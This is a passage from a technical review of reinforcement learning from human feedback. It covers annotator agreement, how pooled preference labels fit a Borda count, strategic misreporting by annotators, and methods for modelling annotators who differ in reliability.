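| Stiennon and colleagues, one model's summaries | not given | 77% | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 73% | not given | not given |
| Bai and colleagues | not given | 63% | not given |

Chance agreement is 25% in the first two rows and 50% in the others. The first two rows follow the detailed table of Ziegler and colleagues. Their main text instead gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and annotators, so either the table or the text must be mislabelled.

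*Active teacher selection for reward learning* cites the last three papers for disagreement of 23% to 37% between annotators and researchers. The 23% corresponds to the 77% agreement that Stiennon and colleagues found on one model's summaries, and the 37% to the 63% agreement from Bai and colleagues. Ouyang and colleagues published only rates that compare annotators with one another, so the range doesn't apply to their paper. In Stiennon and colleagues' work, the researchers also disagreed with each other on 27% of the same kind of comparison, so the 23% isn't simply a rate of annotator error.

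An agreement rate alone can't show why people disagree. Two annotators will agree 72% of the time if each pair has one correct answer and each annotator independently picks it 83% of the time. They will agree equally often if nobody makes mistakes but 17% of people firmly prefer the other response in each pair. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers who had discussed the comparisons agreed about 95% of the time, which is some evidence that unclear standards contributed to the disagreement. Agreement also depends on the question annotators are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), they agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately.

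### How screening produces one overseer

Suppose half the applicants for a labelling job share the researchers' taste and match their answers 85% of the time, while the other half prefer more detail and match them 65% of the time. A long enough test with a 75% cutoff will reject almost everyone in the second half. The remaining annotators' labels will look much like those of one overseer who makes occasional mistakes, but only because the test excluded people with different preferences, and no later analysis of the labels can recover those preferences.

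A test can instead target carelessness by using easy pairs, where one response is clearly better and differences in taste matter less. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for language models, required candidates to get at least nine out of ten such pairs right, and hired 16 of the 50 people it tested. These careful annotators still disagreed often on the real questions, where their agreement ranged from about 60% to 74% across task categories.

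It is uncertain how much screening changed the labels in the early papers. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group without a screening test, and its members agreed with each other 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the annotators who agreed least didn't improve their reward model, although they had already screened all their annotators.

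Other evidence suggests that the screened annotators were largely interchangeable. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups and fitted reward models to four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of those four groups 72.4% of the time and those of the fifth group 69.6%. All the annotators had passed the same test and read the same instructions, so this is weak evidence about people outside the pool.

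### Human comparisons in 2026

By 2026, developers had several other sources of reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) discusses human feedback alongside AI feedback, in which a model makes the judgements, and verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical answer or runs the code a model has written. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that developers who check correctness still have to decide whether to reward other things, such as style or length.

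For tasks without a single correct answer, developers can use a rubric, a list of criteria that a model checks one by one. In *RubricArmor* (2026), the reward is the share of the $m$ criteria that the response meets:

$$s(x,y)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m v(x,y,c_i),$$

where $v$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $c_i$ and 0 otherwise. A response that meets three criteria out of four scores 0.75. Everyone's responses face the same list with the same weights, so the single standard is now explicit. People who disagree with it would have to change the list, which in this case a language model writes.

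*Motif 3* (2026), Motif Technologies' report on its 314-billion-parameter model, describes training that differs greatly from the 2017 loop. The company trained six specialist models by reinforcement learning in 13 domains with verifiers, and a seventh, for software engineering, on examples. It then trained one model to combine their abilities. The report's overview lists no stage in which people compare responses, although a verifier could depend on human preferences. Because this is one company's method, it doesn't show how common such training is.

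Raheja and Pochhi still describe human comparisons followed by reinforcement learning as the standard pipeline, and name GPT-4 and Claude as examples. Their description is better evidence of the method's influence than of what laboratories now do. Bai and colleagues make the case for human comparisons in tasks where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise, and the case is strongest there.

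Researchers also use people's judgements to check the models that replace human raters. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 people rated 900 responses from AI assistants. OpenAI's o3 matched the average human rating better (agreement score 0.58) than individual raters matched the average of the others (0.32). This makes o3 a good predictor of the group's average, but not of disagreement within the group.

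### When the steps return

A model that works as an agent runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next, so its output is again a trajectory. One score at the end may have to cover hundreds of decisions. Motif Technologies dealt with part of this problem before reinforcement learning began, by using a preliminary model to find the decisions that often went wrong in agent trajectories and producing training examples for them. This restores credit for single steps, but it relies on examples rather than comparisons.

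Bai and colleagues took another approach, collecting comparisons during conversations. At each turn, the annotator chose between two responses and the conversation continued from the chosen one, which gave about four comparisons per conversation. Each comparison covered a single step from a shared starting point. The annotator hadn't yet seen where either response would lead, so the choice could depend on expectations, as with the clip that ends just before a crash.

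## What is learned when many people's labels are pooled

Suppose three annotators compare clips A, B and C and never make a mistake. From best to worst, Ana ranks the clips A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cara ranks them C, A, B. When their answers are pooled, two thirds favour A over B (Ana and Cara), two thirds favour B over C (Ana and Ben), and two thirds favour C over A (Ben and Cara). The majority preferences form a cycle, even though each annotator's ranking is consistent.

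A reward predictor gives each clip a single number, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The Bradley-Terry fit gives all three clips the same reward. Clip A wins 2/3 of its comparisons with B and 1/3 of those with C, an average of 1/2, and B and C also average 1/2. Equal rewards predict 1/2 for every pair, so the upward and downward gradients on each clip's reward cancel. The loss is 0.693 per comparison, the same as for guessing. A researcher who saw only the loss might conclude that the annotators had answered at random, although all three would repeat every answer if asked again.

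A small change in each person's share of the labels breaks the tie. If Ana supplies 40% of the labels for each pair and the other two supply 30% each, A gets the highest reward, then B, then C, even though 60% of the labels comparing A and C still favour C.

### A group is not one noisy annotator

Pooled labels from several annotators can't always be modeled as the labels of one annotator who makes ordinary mistakes. A single Bradley-Terry annotator's error rates depend on the reward gaps between options, and those gaps add up: if A is 1 above B and B is 1 above C, then A is 2 above C. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that the gaps implied by pooled answers from several such annotators need not add up. In the paper's example, one annotator's rewards for three options are 1, 2 and 3, and another's are 1, 2 and 4. The pooled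 answers imply a gap of 1.00 between the lower two options and 1.42 between the upper two, but 2.40 between the top and bottom, not 2.42.

That mismatch is tiny because the two annotators agree on the order. Suppose instead that Ana ranks three clips A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cara ranks them C, A, B. If each values their favourite at 10, the next at 5 and the last at 0, and makes Bradley-Terry errors, then A beats B in 66% of the pooled answers, which implies a reward gap of 0.67. B is also 0.67 above C, so A should be 1.35 above C, but the pooled answers put A 0.67 below C.

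This happens because the logistic function flattens at both ends. Suppose one annotator's reward for clip A is 6 higher than for clip B, and another's is 2 lower. The average gap is 2, and a single annotator with that gap would choose A 88% of the time. In the two annotators' pooled labels, A is chosen only 56% of the time, so the fitted gap is 0.23. The annotator with the gap of 6 already chooses A 99.8% of the time, so a larger gap would hardly change their answers.

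### The fit ranks by Borda count

Since no set of rewards can reproduce such answers exactly, the fit has to compromise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that it ranks the options by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. With $n$ options, and $p(a,b)$ for the share of pooled answers that favour $a$ over $b$, the Borda count is

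$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b).$$

This is the average share of answers that $a$ wins against the other options. (Their version also counts each option as half a win against itself, which doesn't affect the order.)

The proof uses the slope of the loss, which for each comparison is the predicted probability minus the label. At the best fit, the slopes for each option add up to zero, so

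$$\sum_{b\neq a}\hat P(a,b)=\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b),$$

where $\hat P(a,b)$ is the predicted probability that $a$ beats $b$. The fitted rewards therefore reproduce every option's average win rate, even if they get the individual pairs wrong. Now suppose $a$ has a higher fitted reward than $b$. The formula then makes $a$ the favourite when the two meet, and gives $a$ a better chance than $b$ against every other opponent. So $a$ has the higher predicted win rate, and since predicted and actual win rates are equal, $a$ also has the higher Borda count.

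The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can assign any value to each option. If all the labels come from one Bradley-Terry overseer, the Borda order is the same as the order of that person's rewards, and the method works as intended.

With several error-free annotators, an option's Borda count amounts to its average percentile in their personal rankings. It depends on how many options each person ranks below that option, not on how much better they think it is. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can help by limiting the influence of a small group with extreme preferences, but can also do harm by discounting people who have a lot at stake.

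The theorem was tested in a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 are worth their own number to everyone. Above 0.8, an option is worth twice its number to half the people and nothing to the rest, so the average value keeps rising with the option's number. The Borda count drops from about 0.9 to 0.45 at 0.8, because half the people rank options above that point last. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda count, not the average.

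### A majority with little at stake

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the practical problem with a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The minority from low-income families need this information to see how they could afford college.

The example doesn't specify payoffs, so suppose that showing the information takes 1 point from each high-income user, who make up 80% of users, and gives 10 points to each of the other 20%. The average effect is $0.8\times(-1)+0.2\times10=+1.2$, so the chatbot should show it. If everyone answers without error, only 20% of answers choose showing it, and its fitted reward is 1.39 lower than that of leaving it out. With Bradley-Terry errors, the high-income users choose it by mistake 27% of the time, which raises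 the pooled share to 41.5%, but its fitted reward is still lower by 0.34. Raising the minority's gain from 10 to 1,000 would change neither result, because those users already choose the information practically every time.

Shirali and colleagues give the reverse case, in which nine people in ten slightly prefer a response that the tenth finds offensive. That response gets 56% of the pooled labels, although its average reward is −0.1, compared with 0.5 for the alternative.

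With only two options, the Borda count is a majority vote. With three or more, it can also depart from the majority. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value option P at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value Q at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values R at 2. P has the highest average value (6, against 2.8 for Q and 2 for R) and beats each of the others by 60% to 40%. But Q beats R by 90% to 10%, which raises Q's Borda count to 65%, above P's 60%. The fit therefore ranks Q first and predicts that 54% of people prefer Q to P, when 60% prefer P.

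### The other options in the data

The Borda count averages over opponents, so it depends on which opponents are in the data and how often they appear. Shirali and colleagues show this with an example of three responses and two equally common types of annotator, whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry model.

| Response | Reward for one half | Reward for the other half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
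| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Y has the highest average and wins 50.2% of its direct comparisons with X. But X beats Z 57.5% of the time, compared with 52.0% for Y. The more often Z appears, the more this difference helps X. The next table gives the share of comparisons that X and Y each win against the other two responses, with X and Y always sampled equally often.

| Z's share of the data | X wins | Y wins | Higher fitted reward |
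|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50.09% | 50.28% | Y |
| 4% | 50.38% | 50.35% | X |
| One third | 53.6% | 51.1% | X |

Raising Z's share from 2% to 4% moves X above Y, although nobody's opinion of any response has changed. The differences in those two rows are far too small to detect in a dataset of ordinary size, but the order depends on how often each response is sampled, even with unlimited data. When the three responses appear equally often, the error is larger and would be easier to detect.

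If people make more mistakes because the formula halves every reward gap, Y correctly ranks first again with equal sampling. The logistic function is nearly a straight line for small gaps, so averaging people's choice probabilities has nearly the same effect as averaging their rewards.

The dependence on sampling arises because people's preferences differ. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies public rankings in which users vote on the outputs of competing AI models. It shows that even if all voters share the same preferences, a company can gain by entering copies of its own model, but only because each copy gets another chance at a lucky score, an advantage that disappears with unlimited votes. When voters' preferences differ, near-copies of an option can alter the ranking however many votes come in.

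In another example from Shirali and colleagues, the option that wins is one nobody strongly wants. A third of annotators value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third value short summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0. The rest value medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons. It would take about 100,000 judgements of a pair to distinguish that from an even split. If the annotators made no mistakes, medium summaries would win 67%, and a few dozen judgements could be enough to show that they win more than half.

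To see how often this matters for real opinions, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys and estimated how much each political group valued each answer. On 306 questions (20%), sampling the answers differently could change the Borda order, and on 136 it could change the top answer. In half of the cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because the researchers searched for the smallest change that would alter each ranking. They also calculated the comparisons from a model, since the respondents had picked only one answer. On most questions, the Borda order matched the order of average rewards, possibly because the groups had answered alike.

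### Why compare with the average?

A medium summary gives everyone 1 point, while a long one gives a third of them 4 points and the rest nothing. Some people would call the medium summary a fair compromise, so it isn't obvious that the fit has failed.

Shirali and colleagues defend the average by pointing out that comparisons leave a constant undetermined in each person's rewards. A rule for combining people's rewards therefore shouldn't rank options differently when 100 is added to all of one person's rewards. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums meet this requirement. Choosing whatever is best for the worst-off person doesn't, because adding 100 to someone's rewards can change who is worst off. Equal weights are then the natural choice, though Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might reasonably give disadvantaged people more weight.

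Another difficulty is that different people's rewards are not in comparable units. These models infer the size of a person's rewards from how rarely they make mistakes, so if two annotators care equally, the more careful one is assigned larger rewards and counts for more in the average.

### What anonymous labels cannot reveal

No algorithm could reliably recover the average value people place on an option from anonymous comparisons, even if everyone agreed that the average was the right target. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for error-free annotators with two populations in which everyone values option A at 0. In the first, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In the second, half value B at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. Half of the answers favour B in both populations, so the data are the same, but B is better on average in the first and A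 is better in the second.

Bradley-Terry errors carry some information about the strength of preferences, but the college example shows that it isn't enough to determine the average effect. With those errors, 41.5% of answers in the example favoured showing the aid information, although the average effect of seeing it was +1.2 points. A population in which every user lost 0.34 points from seeing it would also produce 41.5%, so no number of anonymous labels can distinguish the two populations.

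Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous model of choice. One of their proofs adds indifferent people to a population and multiplies everyone else's rewards to keep the averages the same. If 99% of people are indifferent and the other 1% have their rewards multiplied by 100, the share choosing either option in any pair is between 49.5% and 50.5%. Increasing the indifferent share and the multiplier brings this split as close to 50% as one likes, whatever the true order is.

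How much this costs in the worst case is the subject of Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average that a method achieves. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and each person answers one question, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

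for some population, where $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. At $\beta=5$, a person chooses the best possible option over the worst possible one 99.3% of the time, and the bound is about 2.5. For any method, there is then a population that gets only about 40% of the average utility it could have had. For large $\beta$, the worst case for the Borda count is at least about twice as bad. These are worst cases over all possible populations, and the Pew results suggest that real ones are often much milder.

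Pooling can also recover the order of people's average utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues write each person's utility for an option as the average plus a personal deviation. They prove that the fitted rewards have the same order as the averages if the deviations for all options are independent draws from the same distribution, such as a normal one. Disagreement then affects every option alike, so it doesn't change the order.

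This describes random error better than it does differences in taste. In the college example, nearly all the disagreement concerns one option. Tastes also tend to cover whole groups of options. Someone who likes fast movement will probably rate most fast clips above average, so their deviations for those clips aren't independent. In such cases the theorem no longer guarantees that the order is right, though it may still be.

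### A reason to answer dishonestly

A single overseer gains nothing by lying to a system trained to learn their goal, but an annotator whose labels are pooled with other people's might. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that voters are known to have an incentive to misreport their preferences under the Borda count, and that annotators have the same incentive.

Suppose three of five annotators rank three clips A, B, C from best to worst, and the other two rank them B, A, C. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and all of those with C, so its Borda count, the average of the two, is 80%. B's is 70%, so A gets the highest reward. The two who prefer B could instead answer as if they ranked the clips B, C, A, even though they think C is the worst. A would then win only 60% of its comparisons with C, and its Borda count would fall to 60%. B's would stay at 70%, so B would get the highest reward.

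To do this, an annotator has to know which options are close rivals and see them in comparisons with weaker ones. Contractors who compare clips of a robot know little about either and have no obvious reason to care which behaviour wins. People who will have to live with the trained system have a stronger motive. Each annotator also has more influence when fewer people do the work. The most active annotators for Bai and colleagues each supplied about 4% of the data on average, which could settle a close contest. If the database doesn't record who gave each answer, it is also hard to notice someone who always votes against the same kind of behaviour.

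### From separate options to clips

These results concern separate options, each with its own reward. Gölz and colleagues explicitly set aside the problem of estimating preferences in one situation from answers about similar ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that ranking theory usually deals with a fixed list of items, while RLHF keeps generating new ones. The clip pipeline violates every assumption behind the Borda theorem.

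Pairs aren't drawn uniformly, and when annotators disagree, the choice of pairs can determine the ranking. Suppose the program asks Ana, Ben and Cara about A against B and B against C, but never about C against A. Two thirds of the answers favour A over B, and two thirds favour B over C, so the fit puts A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. It then predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, although two thirds of the annotators prefer C. Asking only about B against C and C against A would put B first and A last. Selecting pairs on which the predictors disagree may not expose the mistake, because predictors fitted to enough of these answers would all favour A over C, so the program would be unlikely to select that pair.

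When a single overseer's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the comparisons connect all the options, the choice of pairs affects how quickly the fit improves but not the reward it converges to. When the labels come from a group, the choice of pairs can change that reward too. The policy influences which pairs are compared, because it produces the clips. As the agent repeats a behaviour that earns a high reward, that behaviour takes up more of the database, much as response Z did, and can change how the others are ranked. Gölz and colleagues find that correlation between the two items in a pair can make the loss of average utility arbitrarily large, but they prove this for training that keeps the policy near a starting model, which the 2017 robot experiments didn't do.

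When rewards are summed over steps, the learned ranking also need not match the Borda count. Suppose four clips show no jump, one jump, two jumps and a spin. For half the annotators, each jump is worth 1 and the spin 0.5. For the other half, each jump is worth −1 and the spin −1.5. If everyone answers without error, all of them prefer one jump to the spin, and they split evenly on every other pair. The Borda counts are therefore 67% for one jump, 50% for none, 50% for two and 33% for the spin.

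No summed reward can rank the clip with one jump strictly first. If a jump earns a positive reward, a clip with two jumps earns more, and if it earns a negative reward, a clip with no jumps earns more. The best fit gives a jump 0 and the spin −0.69, so the three other clips tie. In this example, the summed reward gives the same order as the average reward, so departing from the Borda count isn't always harmful. The fit matches the total number of times each kind of step appears in winning clips, rather than the number of times each clip wins.

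The Borda theorem also covers only the order of the options, but a policy's choices between gambles depend on the sizes of the rewards as well. When error-free labels are pooled, those sizes reflect how widely people agree, so a trivial improvement that 95% of people prefer produces a larger reward gap than a vital one that 60% prefer.

Finally, a neural network learns from features that clips share rather than fitting a separate number to each clip, and sometimes these features indicate whose standard applies. Siththaranjan and colleagues found this in the data from Bai and colleagues, where some labels judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke harmful answers, so a reward model could use the prompt to predict which standard applied. To make the model pool the two standards, they had to relabel a random half of the data by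 the opposite standard, using GPT-3.5.

They then tested the reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The model trained on the pooled labels scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness labels and 52.4% for the model trained only on helpfulness labels. Pooling therefore produced a compromise that matched neither set of labeling instructions.

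Shirali and colleagues found less damage when they trained a language model on labels from three simulated types of user, one preferring long responses, one short and one medium. The pooled reward model agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. Training on labels that all three types agreed on raised agreement to 93.9%, so pooling probably explains less than half of the errors.

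Clips, like the prompts, can indicate who labeled them. If different contractors judged different stages of an Atari agent's play, a network could learn one contractor's preferences about unskilled play and another's about skilled play, without averaging the two.

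## Annotators who share a goal but differ in reliability

Two contractors can want exactly the same thing from a robot and still give different answers, because one of them watches the clips more carefully. This is a milder break with the assumption of a single overseer, since one reward function still lies behind every label. The usual way to model it gives each annotator $k$ their own rationality parameter:

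$$P_k[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_k(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

The totals $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the same for every annotator. If they differ by 1, an annotator with $\beta=3$ picks the better clip 95% of the time, one with $\beta=0.5$ picks it 62% of the time, and one with $\beta=0$ guesses at random.

### How much each label should count

With this formula, the slope of the loss for a label from annotator $k$ is $\beta_k(P_k-\mu(1))$. The 2017 formula lacks the factor $\beta_k$. While the network still gives both clips the same total, a label from the annotator with $\beta=3$ pushes the totals apart six times as strongly as a label from the one with $\beta=0.5$, and a guesser's label has no effect.

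The same reasoning applies to combining several people's answers about one pair. If their errors are independent, each vote should count in proportion to the logarithm of the odds that it is right. That weight is 2.94 for someone who is right 95% of the time and 0.85 for someone who is right 70% of the time. If three of the less reliable annotators disagree with the reliable one, their combined weight is only 2.54, so the reliable annotator is still more likely to be right.

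Ignoring these differences does limited harm when all the annotators see the same mix of pairs. Each picks the better clip at least half the time, so the Borda count still puts the clips in the right order. The sizes of the rewards are distorted more. Suppose half the annotators have $\beta=2$ and half have $\beta=0.2$. Their pooled answers imply a gap of 0.92 between two clips whose totals differ by 1, and 1.53 when the totals differ by 3. The second gap is three times the first but looks only 1.7 times as large, which can change whether a gamble seems worthwhile.

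### Annotators who know only part of the task

Using one $\beta$ per person assumes that each person is equally reliable about everything, a limitation that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out. If reliability depends on what the clips show, the fitted reward can even rank them in the wrong order. Suppose everyone prefers clip A to B and B to C, but A shows an unfamiliar movement that is hard to judge. Annotators pick A over B 55% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 99% of the time. A's Borda count is 57.5% and B's is 72%, so the fit ranks B first, although A wins both of its comparisons.

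In *The Expertise Problem*, the researchers made $\beta$ depend on the pair of clips:

$$\beta_k(\sigma^1,\sigma^2)=a\,e^{-\lVert b\,([g(\sigma^1),\,g(\sigma^2)]-c_k)\rVert^2}.$$

Here $g$ picks out the features that expertise depends on, $c_k$ is the centre of annotator $k$'s speciality, and $b$ controls how quickly reliability falls with distance from that centre. The paper prints the formula without the minus sign. They extended *B-Pref* with four simulated annotators whose specialities covered the range of these features, then trained PEBBLE on two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged robot walk. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the final scores over five runs. A perfect score is about 1,000.

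| Who answers | How the program picks pairs | Pole | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| a random annotator | predictors disagree | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| the best annotator for the pair | predictors disagree | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| the best annotator for the pair | clips are similar | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| the best annotator for the pair | both | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

The standard algorithm, in the first row, did badly on both tasks. The improvement on the walking robot is far too large to be luck, but results on the pole task varied so much between runs that five runs provide only weak evidence.

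The last two rows address pairs that no annotator can judge well. If one annotator understands slow walking and another understands running, neither can judge a slow clip against a fast one well. Choosing similar clips avoids such pairs, but comparing two similar clips may reveal little about the reward. The researchers suggest this is why this rule alone did worse on the pole.

The program could find the best annotator for each pair only by reading the $\beta$ functions that defined the simulation. A real system would have to estimate these functions, a problem the researchers left open. Their results therefore measure how much bad labels reduce PEBBLE's performance, and roughly how much of that loss could be avoided with perfect knowledge of the annotators' expertise.

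### Choosing whom to ask

Always asking the most reliable annotator isn't necessarily the best policy, because mistakes carry information about the size of a difference in reward. Barnett and colleagues therefore choose the annotator whose answer is expected to improve the learner's estimate most. They write the reward of an item as a weighted sum of its features and assume that the learner knows everyone's $\beta$. The learner keeps a probability for every possible set of weights and repeats four steps:

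1. It draws two items at random.
2. For each annotator, it works out how likely each answer is, what it would believe after that answer, and how large its remaining error would be on average.
3. It asks the annotator with the smallest expected error.
4. It updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, using that annotator's $\beta$.

They tested this way of choosing annotators on a simulated restaurant guide with three features (cleanliness, spiciness and whether the restaurant suited vegans). The 21 simulated annotators had $\beta$ values evenly spaced from 0 to 4, and each of the 100 runs had 100 questions. The method gave more accurate weights than always asking the annotator with the highest $\beta$, picking one at random, or always asking the one with $\beta=1$.

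The best annotator to query changed as the learner became more certain. At first, the learner queried annotators with a high $\beta$, whose answers quickly settle which of two restaurants is better. Once it was fairly sure which was better, it turned to annotators with a lower $\beta$, whose mistakes show how much better. Barnett and colleagues prove that the learner's beliefs converge to the true weights if every annotator's $\beta$ is positive and finite, which excludes annotators who never make a mistake.

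### Acting or asking

Every question takes time or money that the agent could have spent on its task. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* models this trade-off as a "hidden utility bandit". In an ordinary multi-armed bandit, a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines, or arms, with unknown payouts. Here, each arm produces items at random, and each item has a hidden utility. At every step, the agent does one of two things:

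- It pulls an arm, sees which item comes out and earns that item's utility, but isn't shown how much it earned.
- It pays a chosen annotator to compare two items drawn at random.

The agent tries to maximize its total reward, with later rewards discounted. In the paper's main example, the agent recommends AI conferences to a doctoral student. Application papers have a relevance of 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. The first conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, for an average relevance of 6.6. The second has 20% application papers and 80% benchmark papers, for an average of 5.6. If application papers had a relevance of 6 instead of 8, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better. The three kinds of paper rank in the same order in both cases, so the agent needs to know their relevance values as well as their order.

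Three professors can answer questions, with $\beta$ values of 0, 0.01 and 50. They charge nothing, but each question takes a day, and the student gets no recommendation that day.

The proposed solution, active teacher selection, assigns a probability to each combination in a finite list of possible utilities and conference contents. Before each step, it simulates many possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected total utility. It plans several steps ahead and can decide not to ask at all, whereas the rule of Barnett and colleagues considers only the next answer.

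The researchers tested active teacher selection on 20 such problems, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps on each. They compared it with "naive" agents that spent the first 50, 100 or 200 steps choosing at random between recommending and asking, estimated the utilities once, and then always recommended the conference that looked best. This imitates the usual practice of collecting labels before training. The active and naive agents all recommended the best conference about twice as often as an agent that recommended at random. Active teacher selection had the highest discounted earnings and the most accurate estimates of relevance.

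Two features of the comparison favoured it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 200 steps account for 87% of the total weight, so any agent that explores at random during them will score badly even if it makes no mistakes afterwards. The naive agents also estimated utilities only from the professor with $\beta=0.01$, who prefers an application paper to a theory paper just 51.7% of the time. In 200 steps, they would have collected about 11 of this professor's answers for each pair of topics, which seems too few to explain how often they found the best conference.

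A second test measured the gain from choosing whom to ask. The agent could decide whether to ask a question, but a random professor answered it. The agent recommended all the conferences about equally often, usually failed to identify the best one, and consistently earned less than when it chose the professor. One of the three professors guessed and another did little better, so about two thirds of the agent's questions yielded little or no information. This version also represents all the professors as a single "teacher", so some of the gain may come from knowing who answered, which a system could record without choosing who answers.

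When the professors charged fees, the agent asked fewer questions, took longer to identify the best conference and earned slightly less. In another example, the "teachers" were COVID-19 tests of different prices and accuracies, and the arms were two vaccines and no vaccine. An agent that picked arms at random and never paid for a test earned slightly more than one that used active teacher selection, but didn't find out which vaccine was best.

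The researchers also show how to estimate $\beta$ by asking everyone to compare the same pair. Suppose one person prefers the better item 88% of the time and another 73% of the time. The log-odds are 2 and 1, so the first person's $\beta$ is twice the second's. In simulations with true values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. That is accurate enough to separate a careful annotator from a guesser, but not to distinguish a $\beta$ of 0.01 from one of 0.2.

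Both selection methods track probabilities over a finite list of possible rewards. This works for three weights or three kinds of paper, but not for a neural network with thousands of parameters. The researchers suggest approximate methods for neural networks but leave them to future work.

### When a noisier annotator teaches more

The conference paper-recommendation example includes the claim that the professor with $\beta=0.01$ will sometimes be more informative than the one with $\beta=50$. To see how far this is true, suppose the agent must determine whether two items differ in utility by 2 or by 4. The table gives the chance that an annotator prefers the better item and the number of answers needed to tell the two cases apart by two standard errors.

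| $\beta$ | Gap of 2 | Gap of 4 | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100% | no practical number is enough |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 88.1% | about 35 |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 51.0% | about 40,000 |

The general point is right, since an annotator with $\beta=0.5$ reveals the size of a gap within a few dozen answers. But the professor with $\beta=0.01$ is far too noisy. To decide whether application papers are worth 8 or 6, the agent must tell a gap of 3 over benchmark papers from a gap of 1, which would also take about 40,000 answers from that professor. Each run had only 1,000 steps, so the agent's accurate estimates must have come mainly from the reliable professor's orderings, combined with the limited list of utilities it was considering.

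One answer gives information about a gap $\Delta$ in proportion to $\beta^2P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the chance that the annotator prefers the better item. This is greatest when $\beta\Delta$ is about 2.4, which means the annotator is right about 92% of the time. The ideal annotator is therefore fairly reliable, and the best $\beta$ depends on the gap. This helps explain the restaurant results, where the weights ranged from −10 to 10, so a difference of three points in cleanliness could easily be worth 15. An annotator with $\beta=4$ would practically never get that wrong, while one with $\beta=0.2$ would be right 95% of the time.

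As with a single overseer, all of this depends on mistakes that follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

### Fitting clips when reliability is unknown

Researchers running robot experiments rarely know each annotator's reliability $\beta$. Several proposed methods fit a reward without these values, and they differ in the data they require.

| Approach | Needs to know who gave each label | Answers per pair | Labels in the tests |
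|---|---|---|---|
| learn a $\beta$ for each annotator | yes | one | simulated |
| weight votes by patterns of agreement | yes | one from every annotator | simulated |
| restrain the reward network | no | one | simulated |
| mix several reward networks | no | one | human |

The most direct approach is to learn the reward and every $\beta_k$ together. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) also allows $\beta_k$ to be negative, for an annotator who tends to prefer the worse clip. A negative $\beta_k$ reverses the slope of the loss, so the network learns the opposite of that annotator's answers.

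This creates an ambiguity, because reversing the reward and every $\beta_k$ at once leaves all predictions unchanged. The labels alone can't show which annotators are reliable. Hosseini and colleagues start with all rewards at zero and equal trust in every annotator, so the first update follows the majority. In simulations with three reliable annotators and one who favoured worse clips, this method found the right reward in all 200 runs, compared with 36% of runs when the reward started at large random values. With one reliable annotator and three who favoured worse clips, the method learned the reversed reward every time.

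They then added the method to PEBBLE, with four simulated annotators who each labelled different pairs. When one of the four favoured worse clips, the robot arm learned to sweep an object into a hole about 85% of the time. Ordinary PEBBLE stayed near zero, and RIME, a method that filters out suspicious labels, succeeded roughly half as often as the new method. The advantage was smaller when that annotator guessed instead. An annotator who is consistently wrong can be more useful than one who guesses. With 500 comparisons on a walking robot, replacing one of three guessers with a consistently wrong annotator raised the average score from 263 to 533, and three of the four such swaps helped.

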